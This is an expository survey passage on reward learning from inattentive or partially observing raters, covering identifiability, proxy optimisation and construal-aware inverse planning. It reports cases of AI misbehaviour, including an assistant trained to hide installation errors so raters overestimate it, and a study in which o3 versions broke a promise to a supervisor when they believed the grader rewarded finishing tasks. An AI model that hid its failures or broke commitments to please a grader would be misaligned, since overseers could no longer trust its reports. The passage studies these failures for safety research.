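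| Default towards A | Attention | How much better A is | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.4 |

In the last row, A is the worse answer. Xing proves more generally that, for any reward function, some combination of defaults and attention reproduces the observed choices exactly. If we assume that there are no defaults, the reward must agree with the majority on every pair that raters compared, but the choices don't determine the sizes of the differences. That assumption is hard to accept when people are rating text, because they can see length and format before they read a word.

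Economists who study inattentive consumers face the same difficulty but are more hopeful about it. Kristensen and Zhu show that with enough observed variation, a researcher can recover the systematic part of people's values and of their information costs, even without knowing what those people expected beforehand. This requires exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some observed factor affects one part of the model but not the others. Kristensen and Zhu conclude that "very little can be learned" without such restrictions when little is known about how the choices arise.

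For raters, one such factor could be the time allowed. Suppose 40 percent choose answer A when they have five minutes, and 60 percent do when they have fifteen. The log odds of choosing A rise from −0.4 to 0.4. If the extra time increased attention without changing the default, the rise must come from the difference in reward, so A is better even though most hurried raters rejected it. This conclusion no longer follows if raters are also less impressed by polish after fifteen minutes, because that would cause part of the rise. Swapping the answers' positions on the screen is a safer experiment, but it removes only the effect of position, because an answer's polish doesn't change with its position.

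Xing's result applies to choices that developers collect without changing the conditions, while Kristensen and Zhu's result shows what they could also learn by deliberately changing them. Kristensen and Zhu also find a limit that matters for large teams of raters. When people differ in ways the researcher hasn't recorded, the researcher can't infer what they expected before looking, even from good variation in conditions, without assuming that their expectations were roughly accurate.

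Some priorities don't show up in comparisons of single cases. A person may want a system to avoid harming one group more than another, so whether a decision is acceptable depends on what the system does in other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that a researcher cannot learn the strongest priorities of this kind from choices between outputs for one case at a time, even if the researcher already suspects that people hold them. For example, someone comparing two chatbot answers can't tell whether the chatbot gives one group of users worse advice, however carefully they read.

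### Low attention and the number of labels

When there are no defaults, the majority will pick the better answer if there are enough raters, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose one answer is better by 2 points. With full attention, the majority of three labels favors the better answer about 96 percent of the time. With a tenth of the attention, only 55 percent of raters choose the better answer, and it takes about 270 labels for the majority to be similarly reliable. With a hundredth of the attention, it takes about 27,000 labels.

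The pattern follows from the β² in the information per label. At low attention, a further tenfold drop means that developers need about a hundred times as many labels. Xing proves that the number must grow at this rate for any statistical method whatsoever. For n labels, a difference of δ in one direction or the other, and a chance of error of at most e,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{4(1-2e)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

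A related result is that choosing each new comparison based on earlier answers, however cleverly, can't make up for raters' inattention unless it leads to pairs that they examine more closely.

This gives a reason to prefer fewer, slower judgments. If attention rises in proportion to time, and a developer can pay for either one fifteen-minute judgment or fifteen one-minute judgments, each quick label would carry 1/225 of the information in the slow one, so all fifteen together would carry 1/15 of it. The real advantage will be smaller, because attention surely doesn't rise linearly forever and one judgment reflects one person's taste. Still, the number of labels is a poor measure of how much information a dataset contains.

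### When raters notice different things

The analysis so far assumes a single level of attention for each comparison. In practice, one rater may check the facts while another reads for tone, and developers pool their labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's inputs. Their main examples are raters with different preferences and datasets that mix different instructions, but the definition also covers which features a rater looked at.

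When all pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. In Xing's example, A wins 52.5 percent of its comparisons and B wins about 55 percent, so B ranks first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the majority favors the answer with the higher average value in every pair, but the reward model still ranks the answers wrongly. Answer A is worth 10 points to 60 percent of raters and nothing to the rest. Answer B is worth 3 points to 90 percent of raters and 1 point to the rest. Answer C is worth 2 points to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both B and C with 60 percent of the vote, and B beats C with 90 percent. B therefore wins 65 percent of its comparisons on average and A wins 60 percent, so the reward model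 scores B above A, although A is worth more than twice as much on average and the majority prefers it.

Each vote also counts the same however much is at stake. Suppose one rater in ten notices that an answer recommends a poisonous dose, while the other nine find it slightly friendlier than the alternative. The dangerous answer wins 90 percent of the votes. No change to the fitting procedure can fix this in general. One of the paper's proofs compares two populations of raters. In the first, half value an option at 3 points more than the alternative and half at 1 point less. In the second, half value it at 1 point more and half at 3 points less. The option is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but the votes split evenly in both.

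Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the learned reward with the average of what the raters perceive, which is a reasonable standard when raters want different things. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, although those students would benefit greatly. The average takes into account how much more the poorer students have at stake.

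When raters differ because some of them overlooked a feature, their average is wrong. If one rater in five notices correctness, its average perceived worth is 0.6 points, which is still less than the polished answer's 1 point. Even a method that recovered the average perfectly would therefore wrongly rank the polished answer higher.

### Whether more raters average the errors away

Combining the judgments of many raters should cancel out individual mistakes under some conditions. The classic argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that people's votes are correct independently of one another, and that each person is right more than half the time. The chance that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. For example, if each rater is right 60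 percent of the time, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98 percent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate when each rater is usually wrong. The occasional checker in the opening example chooses the correct answer 39 percent of the time. With 101 such raters, the correct answer wins a majority only about 1 percent of the time.

Under some conditions, averaging works even if no rater is fully attentive. If raters pay equal attention to every comparison and don't use defaults, the ranking stays intact. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for errors in how raters value answers. If these errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution isn't too unusual, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value.

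Overlooking features at random can also be harmless. Suppose each rater has an even chance of noticing correctness and, separately, an even chance of noticing polish. A quarter of them notice neither and guess. Although the raters miss half the features on average, the correct plain answer still wins about 65 percent of the votes against the wrong polished one, because they overlook polish as often as correctness. How much raters overlook therefore matters less than whether they all tend to overlook the same thing.

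Raters may make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other, because common causes correlate their votes. The causes listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include shared evidence, shared ways of looking at a problem, and circumstances such as noise or heat. Raters on one project read the same two answers, often under the same instructions and time limit, and all of them can easily see how polished each answer is.

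A more realistic theorem in the same entry allows for this. It assumes that people's judgments are independent once we account for their shared circumstances, and that those circumstances help more often than they mislead. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they are neutral. Suppose that in 85 percent of pairs, superficial features favor the better answer and each rater is right 70 percent of the time. In the other 15 percent, those features mislead and each rater is right 30 percent of the time. One rater is right 64 percent of the time overall, and a huge panel is right 85 percent of the time. Adding raters therefore improves overall accuracy, but in the misleading pairs it lowers accuracy from 30 percent to almost zero. Those pairs may include the confident, well-written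 errors that developers most want to catch.

Having several raters can also help if developers record who gave each judgment. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) considers raters who each respond to the relevant features and to some irrelevant ones. It gives conditions under which a learner can separate the two by finding what all the raters have in common. One condition is that no irrelevant feature influences every rater, which fails if they all favour polished answers. Another is that every rater's judgments depend on all the relevant features, which fails if even one rater never checks the facts.

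## Mathematical results on training against a reward learned from a partial view

A reward model that leaves out something important can still rank existing answers well. Suppose, as before, that correctness is worth 3 points and polish 1, but the fitted reward counts only polish. Among the answers that raters compared, 80 percent of the polished ones and 60 percent of the plain ones are correct. Polished answers are worth 3.4 points on average and plain ones 1.8, so choosing by polish alone works well.

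Training changes which answers the chatbot gives. Suppose it starts giving even smoother answers, which are worth 2 points for polish but gloss over difficulties and are correct only 20 percent of the time. These answers are worth 2.6 points on average, less than the old polished ones, but their fitted reward is twice as high, so further training makes them more common. This problem was not visible in the original data because polish and correctness were correlated there.

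### When improving one thing uses up another

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a world in which a person values several attributes and more of each is always better. The person gives an AI system a proxy measure of value that depends on only some of these attributes. The proxy rises with each attribute it covers, but may weight them incorrectly. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

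They prove that if the system keeps improving the proxy and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers, and get a higher score.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

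| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because revenue and quality start out low. The system reaches its best possible state partway through, but further optimisation keeps raising the proxy and leaves the system worse than it began. Designers who tracked only the proxy would see improvement throughout.

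Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always bad. If an hour spent on polish always did more good than an hour spent on accuracy, it would be right to spend every hour on polish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a further theorem about when the loss can be arbitrarily large. The theorem assumes that any sufficiently extreme state is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to any level we name, however low. This holds for every incomplete proxy of this kind and every optimisation method. In the table, the floor of 0 limits the damage.

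Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resource used to increase it. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, value and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the resources needed per unit increase in an attribute never approach zero.

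The theorems cover only attributes with no weight in the proxy, so they don't directly apply to a rater who gives a feature a fifth of its proper weight. If the recommender's proxy gave diversity and well-being that much weight, they would end at about 1.4 each and the other two attributes at about 6.9 each. The true value would be 16.6, slightly higher than at the start. A small weight helps less without diminishing returns. If value and resource use were both plain sums, the system would still put everything into the attributes with the highest weights.

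Small errors in the learned reward can also do great damage in tasks with many steps. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the system earns a large reward for reaching a goal but must then wait a very long time. If the learned reward for an intermediate state is even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the system gets a higher average learned reward by staying in that state and never reaching the goal.

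### Remedies for an incomplete proxy

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level. With a suitable proxy, any rise in the score is then a rise in true value. But there may be little left to gain. In the recommender example, the starting state already uses all the resources, so the system can't improve anything with diversity and well-being fixed at 7. It's also hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

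Another remedy is for the person to update the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity. From the starting state, those are revenue and quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should switch the system off. This procedure guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates. It can also stop short of the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies avoids this. In the combined version, each updated proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves everything else unchanged.

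Regular updates help only if the person can see the current level of every attribute. If raters never check facts, a developer who collects new labels from them every month won't learn that accuracy has fallen.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand was grasping it.

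Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. An AI system passes through a sequence of states s, which has a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what happened. To this rater, the behaviour seems to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The apparent value is the average value of everything that could have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is. The rater then compares these apparent values according to the noisy-rational model.

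A standard learner assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the log odds as differences in true value when they are differences in apparent value. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers the apparent value, G_obs, up to a constant. Training then optimizes the policy for average apparent value, J_obs, instead of average true value, J. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

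Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy π can go wrong compared with a reference policy, here the truly best one. Ē⁺(π) is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's behaviour, counting zero when there is no overestimate, and Ē⁻(π) is the same average for underestimates.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the rater overestimates the policy more than the reference policy, and that it looks better.
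- **Overjustification** means that the rater underestimates the policy less than the reference policy, but that it is actually worse.

Neither definition requires intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of the two must appear under certain conditions. What happened must fully determine what the rater sees. The trained policy must have the highest possible J_obs without being truly best, and the truly best policy must not also have the highest J_obs. The proof uses the fact that a rater's overestimate minus their underestimate is always the apparent value minus the true value. Averaged over a policy's behaviour, this gives

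$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, so the trained policy has more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. The same argument applies to any policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, even if training hasn't reached the exact maximum.

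### The hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure scores 1 point less than an open one.

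Suppose attempts succeed half the time. A rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. The rater therefore assigns a silent log an expected value of −2.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
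| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

An open failure is worth −4, and a silent log seems less bad to the rater, so hiding errors looks best. Training on this rater's choices therefore produces an assistant that hides its errors and that the rater overestimates by 1.5 points on average, which is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors would no longer look best if the rater thought that more than five in six silent logs concealed a failure.

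Too much suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose that attempts succeed only 10 percent of the time and that the rater is 90 percent sure a silent log conceals a failure. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which is still worth 1 but now looks like −4.4 to the rater. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5 and looks it, which is the highest apparent value of any policy. Training would therefore produce an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

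Lang and colleagues prove that the apparent and true averages are equal when the rater knows the policy and reasons ideally about it, so the rater's beliefs would do no harm under those conditions. In the first case, a rater who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would read every silent log as a failure. Real raters are more likely to have formed their expectations from earlier versions of a system, and training can change its behaviour before they update those expectations.

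### Correcting for what raters believe

Lang and colleagues prove that if developers know exactly what the rater believes after each observation, the rater's choices determine the true values up to a constant, except for changes that average out to zero under those beliefs. They call what remains undetermined the ambiguity.

The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, we can infer only their average value from the rater's choices. We could add 100 points to the reward for success with suppressed messages and subtract 100 from the reward for ordinary success without changing any of those choices. A system trained on that reward would hide errors, even though the developers had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

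In another example, an assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. If NumPy installs successfully without a log message, the log is the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. But a sequence's value is the sum of the values of its states, and the rater's judgments of other logs are enough to determine the value of stopping. The learner can then calculate the value of the unlogged success from the average of the two values, so there is no ambiguity.

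Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated raters in four settings where standard RLHF had failed. It produced the best policy in three, including one of the two CUDA settings. They attribute the success in that CUDA setting to luck, because the reward was still ambiguous. In the other CUDA setting, the assistant kept hiding errors. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the recovered values.

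It would be impractical to write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré instead describe beliefs about features. If output x has true feature strengths λᵢ(x), the rater believes them to be εᵢ(x), and each unit of feature i is worth Rᵢ, then

$$\text{true value}=\sum_i \lambda_i(x)R_i,\qquad \text{rater's score}=\sum_i \varepsilon_i(x)R_i$$

In this simplified setting, the rater gives numerical scores. A learner that knows both sets of strengths can work out the true values from these scores if the scored outputs are varied enough. They are varied enough if the true features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the rater believes the scored outputs have.

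In one of their examples, a person reviewing computer code sees all of it but misses a security vulnerability in one block and detects none in the others. The reviewer's scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, so a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits the scores as well as the true reward does.

The problem disappears if the developers add a block whose vulnerability the reviewer notices, even if the reviewer still misses the other one. Suppose working code is worth 2 points, as other blocks have established, and a vulnerability subtracts 5. The reviewer gives −3 to the block with the noticed vulnerability and 2 to the block with the missed one. A learner that knows about the oversight correctly infers a penalty of 5. A learner that assumes the reviewer noticed both vulnerabilities cannot fit both scores, so it infers a compromise penalty of 2.5.

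Developers will rarely know exactly what a reviewer noticed. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of the reviewer's beliefs can be enough. It must be able to represent every combination of true values and scores that the reviewer's real beliefs allow, and it must leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

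### Features that raters see but overlook

Some of these results still apply when partial observation is not literally the problem, as when a rater comparing two answers about medicines can read every word of both.

The theorems about omitted attributes hold regardless of why the proxy omits them, but they assume that it keeps omitting the same ones as the system's behaviour changes. That is plausible when the interface hides an error message. But someone who skips fact-checking might start checking once the answers became absurd, and their new labels could then limit the damage.

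The argument about deceptive inflation and overjustification also applies to a rater who always overlooks the same features, because we can treat the features the rater notices as the observation. This requires that what the rater notices depends only on the answer being rated, but in practice it may also depend on the other answer shown alongside.

The occasional checker from the previous section also violates the assumption, since the same answer looks good when they skim it and bad when they verify the facts. Lang and colleagues point out that their derivation fails when observations are random, because the log odds then no longer equal differences in average apparent value. Training still maximises whatever reward the learner fits, but that reward may not match how good the behaviour looks on average.

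Correcting for a rater's beliefs is much harder when the rater has overlooked something, because developers know which log they showed but usually don't know which claims the rater checked or understood. Lang and Forré give a code example of this kind of oversight, but they assume the learner knows what the reviewer missed. Showing raters more of what happened would help when error messages are hidden, but not when a reviewer has all the code and can't spot the vulnerability.

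### Evidence that training favours the grader

These results assume that training moves a system towards whatever scores well, even when people want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.

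In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

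This experiment is indirect evidence about human raters' oversights, because the grader was automated, the researchers planted the model's beliefs about it, and no rater overlooked anything. It suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader rewards, but not that the model will discover and exploit a human blind spot. The result also comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Experiments in which human raters made more errors after RLHF are more direct evidence.

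## Simulations of demonstrators who plan with a simplified task

A person demonstrating a task can choose only among the routes they have thought of. If a learner assumes that they knew about every route, it treats the ones they overlooked as ones they rejected. When an overlooked route was the only way to a place, the learner concludes that the person doesn't want to go there. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for government financial support because they don't know they qualify. A system that learns from their behaviour could wrongly infer that they aren't interested in the money.

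This error is hard to measure in real people because their true reward cannot be observed. Researchers therefore choose a reward, program a demonstrator to pursue it with some bias or blind spot, and compare the reward the learner infers with the one they chose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) note in *Human irrationality* that simulation can also isolate a single bias, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

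### Mistaking an overlooked route for a dislike

Rane and colleagues built a set of grid mazes based on the story of Alice, who goes to a fast-food franchise because she doesn't know the way into her favourite bakery's courtyard. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of squares. Most squares in a block are impassable, but some are "notches" that a person can walk through. A simulated demonstrator either knows about notches or treats every block as solid.

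In the hardest scenario, the demonstrator prefers the pink goal but overlooks notches. In one of the three mazes, an open path leads to the pink goal, and the demonstrator takes it. In the other two, the only way to the pink goal is through a notch, so the demonstrator settles for the yellow goal. The learner sees one visit to pink and two to yellow.

A standard IRL learner considers different rewards but assumes that the demonstrator planned with the true maze. Rane and colleagues' alternative considers pairs, each consisting of a reward R and a construal T̃, the version of the maze in which the demonstrator planned. By Bayes' rule,

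$$P(R,\tilde T\mid \zeta)\ \propto\ P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

Here ζ is the observed path. The first factor on the right is the probability that a noisy-rational planner with reward R would take that path if the maze worked as T̃ describes. The second is the prior probability of R and T̃ together.

To see how this changes the conclusion, suppose (with invented numbers) that a demonstrator who thinks both goals are reachable goes to the preferred one 90 percent of the time, and that a demonstrator who thinks only yellow is reachable always goes to yellow. Suppose also that all four explanations are equally likely at the start.

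| Explanation | Open maze: goes to pink | First closed maze: goes to yellow | Second closed maze: goes to yellow | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, knows about notches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1% |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 83% |
| Prefers yellow, knows about notches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 7% |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

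The joint learner is about 83 percent confident that the demonstrator prefers pink. The standard learner considers only the two explanations in which the demonstrator knows about notches. Of those, a preference for yellow is nine times as likely as a preference for pink, so the standard learner is wrongly 90 percent confident in yellow.

Rane and colleagues' simulations had the same outcome. In the hard scenario, learning the reward alone led to a confident but wrong conclusion, while learning the reward and the construal together led to the right one. When the demonstrator knew about notches, the two methods did equally well.

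The joint learner's success depends on the open maze. With only the two closed mazes, it would assign a 36 percent probability to the demonstrator preferring pink in this example. This leaves it unsure, which is still better than the standard learner's 99 percent confidence in yellow. The joint learner's success also depends on its prior probability that a demonstrator overlooks notches. If that were below about 8 percent, it would favour yellow even after all three mazes.

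In the simulations, the learner had only two construals to consider, and Rane and colleagues had told it that notches were the feature people might miss. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hand-written list of construals like theirs would be inadequate for them.

The error does the most damage when the learner applies the reward somewhere new. A self-driving taxi that takes Alice to the franchise leaves her no worse off than her own choice did. But if she moves to a town where a bakery and a franchise are side by side, the taxi will still take her to the franchise, even though she would never choose it there.

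### How human observers interpret the same paths

To test how well people can tell whether someone else has overlooked something, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants replays of the simulated demonstrators' paths. Participants answered whether each demonstrator realised they could walk through notches, and whether they preferred the pink goal. In the hard scenario, 70 percent correctly answered that the demonstrator preferred pink. In the other three scenarios, 98 or 99 percent identified the preferred goal.

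The participants' answers about preference correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's conclusions and at 0.757 with the standard learner's. These correlations rest on only four scenarios, and the whole difference between them comes from the hard one. A learner that was certain and right in all four scenarios would correlate with these participants at 0.970, and one that was certain but wrong in the hard scenario would correlate at 0.757. The correlations therefore add nothing to the finding that most participants and the joint learner got the hard scenario right, while the standard learner got it wrong.

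The researchers also told participants that notches can be hard to see, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to them. Even with this hint, 30 percent gave the wrong answer. Most people can evidently use this explanation when someone gives it to them, but the experiment didn't test how often they would think of it themselves.

### How much the error can cost

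Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on the damage. They compare a learner that models the construal with one that assumes the demonstrator planned with the true task. The long-run values of the two resulting policies differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \max_{s,a}\ \lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The discount factor γ determines how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later, and R_max is the largest reward or penalty available in one step. The last factor is the largest mismatch, across all situations and actions, between what an action really leads to and what the demonstrator expects. We calculate the mismatch by summing the absolute differences in probability over all possible outcomes, so it lies between 0 and 2.

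With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 90 times the mismatch. A policy that earns 1 point at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points, and one that loses 1 point at every step is worth −10. Two policies can therefore never differ by more than 20 points, so the bound is uninformative once the mismatch passes 20/90, or about 0.22.

Many ordinary oversights are larger than that. Someone who overlooks an 11 percent chance of slipping on ice has a mismatch of 0.22, because they are wrong by 0.11 about slipping and by 0.11 about not slipping. A demonstrator who mistakes a notch for solid wall has the maximum mismatch of 2, which makes the bound 180 points. The bound depends only on the largest mismatch in the task, so mistaking a notch in a corner that nobody visits raises it as much as mistaking one on the way to the goal.

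The formula comes from a theorem in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The theorem covers an expert and a learner who act in different environments, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. In the mazes, the demonstrator and the learner act in the same environment, but the demonstrator plans as if in a different one, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

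Both papers call the bound tight, but the example Viano and colleagues use to support this reaches only a tenth of it when the discount factor is 0.9. Their expert aims for a state that earns 1 point per step, but the attempt sometimes fails and leads to a state that loses 1 point per step. In the learner's environment, the same attempt always succeeds. The learner tries to match how often the expert was in each state, so it deliberately goes to the bad state as often as the expert landed there by accident. It loses 9 points per unit of mismatch, compared with 90 in the bound. The loss can still be severe, since a mismatch of 2 would take away 18 of the possible 20 points.

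Viano and colleagues also propose a learner that prepares for a mismatch without knowing its form. During training, an imaginary opponent sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. In simulated grids, the standard learner did worse as the mismatch grew, while the new learner stayed close to the ideal. When the mismatch was small, the new learner sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. Its designers have to choose how often the opponent intervenes, which requires a rough idea of how large the mismatch is.

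Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst ones. Freedman and colleagues identify conditions under which the expected loss is zero, and the median loss in their simulations of missing options was also zero. But those simulations mostly drew the demonstrator's options at random. In the closed mazes, by contrast, the missing routes all lead to the pink goal, so someone who overlooks notches sees no way to reach it.

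Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for feedback that seems unrealistic given the options it assumes the person had, and check those options with the person. This wouldn't help in a single closed maze, because going to the yellow goal makes sense for someone who likes yellow. The robot could detect the problem only by comparing mazes and finding that the same person went to pink in one and yellow in the others.

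### Inferring what a driver overlooks

A driver can overlook many combinations of cars, cones and ice patches, so a learner that can choose between only two construals would be inadequate for driving. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* presents a method for this larger problem that infers a driver's general habits of attention from how they drive.

The simulated drivers decide what to consider before they set off. They follow value-guided construal, weighing how much a detail would improve the plan against the effort of thinking about it, but they also have a bias for or against each type of object. Each set of objects C that a driver could consider has a score:

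$$\text{score}(C)=U(\pi_C)-|C|+\sum_{i\in C}\lambda_i$$

The first two terms are the plan's real value and the mental effort, as in the maze experiments. λᵢ is a weight for the driver's bias towards or against objects of that type. The driver's choice among the sets is noisy-rational, with the score in place of the reward. If the weight for ice is −10, the driver will probably overlook an ice patch unless considering it improves the plan by more than the 11 points needed to outweigh the bias and the effort.

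The researchers first simulated a driver on a small grid. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the destination, loses 100 for hitting a parked car or a wall, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice has no penalty, but a car that drives onto it slips sideways 40 percent of the time and may hit something. In one layout, a fully attentive driver avoids both ice patches. A driver with an ice weight of −10 crosses the first patch and avoids the second, and one with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

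The researchers then tested whether ordinary IRL could explain an inattentive driver's behaviour by adjusting the reward. They simulated 100 drives in a single layout by a driver with an ice weight of −10. They gave the IRL learner the true reward, to which it could add separate bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between cones. It could also change the discount factor and the amount of randomness.

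No combination reproduced the drives. The inattentive driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the best-fitting IRL policy mostly crossed the first and largely avoided the second. It was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the destination. This is probably because the inattentive driver treats ice as ordinary road. A learner that assumes the driver knows about the slipping has to offset the danger with a bonus for ice, and one bonus can't offset different dangers in different places.

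This doesn't rule out a reward that fits, since the learner tried only a few adjustments in one layout. A reward with a separate value for every square might have matched the drives, but it would have represented the driver as liking particular squares of that road, so it would be useless on any other.

When the learner modelled attention instead, it could often recover the drivers' biases. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different weights for ice, cones and parked cars, and observed each for 125 drives across 25 layouts. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true weights, but those for parked cars were less accurate. Crashes carried such a large penalty that the drivers usually considered parked cars whatever their bias, and the bias therefore had little effect on their driving.

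A larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, in which drivers had to merge, change lanes or give way. A trained neural network drove one car, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. To simulate inattention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network. In one highway scene, it drove almost normally when the only visible vehicle was one ahead that it needed to pass, but crashed when the only visible vehicle was behind it.

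Three weights influenced which vehicle the network could see. They applied to the vehicle's position relative to the car's direction of travel, the difference between the two headings, and whether the vehicle was approaching. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights and gave the learner 80 nine-second drives from each, or 12 minutes of driving. This was about the minimum the method needed, and the learner's estimates matched the true weights well.

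The conditions favoured the learner, which was given the reward and the three possible biases and used the same model of attention that had generated the behaviour. Each simulated driver also kept the same picture of the road for a whole drive, whereas a real driver may notice a car halfway through. All the behaviour the learner analysed was synthetic, so the test doesn't show whether 12 minutes would be enough for a human driver, or whether the model of attention describes human drivers.

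Assuming a known reward also removes the hardest part of the problem. A person who drives over ice may have overlooked the danger or may not mind it. If the learner already knows how much the person minds a crash, only the first explanation is left.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. If we know what a person would do in every situation but assume nothing about how they plan, any reward is consistent with what we know. This is because, for any reward, some way of planning produces the same behaviour, such as a procedure that ignores the reward and always does what the person did.

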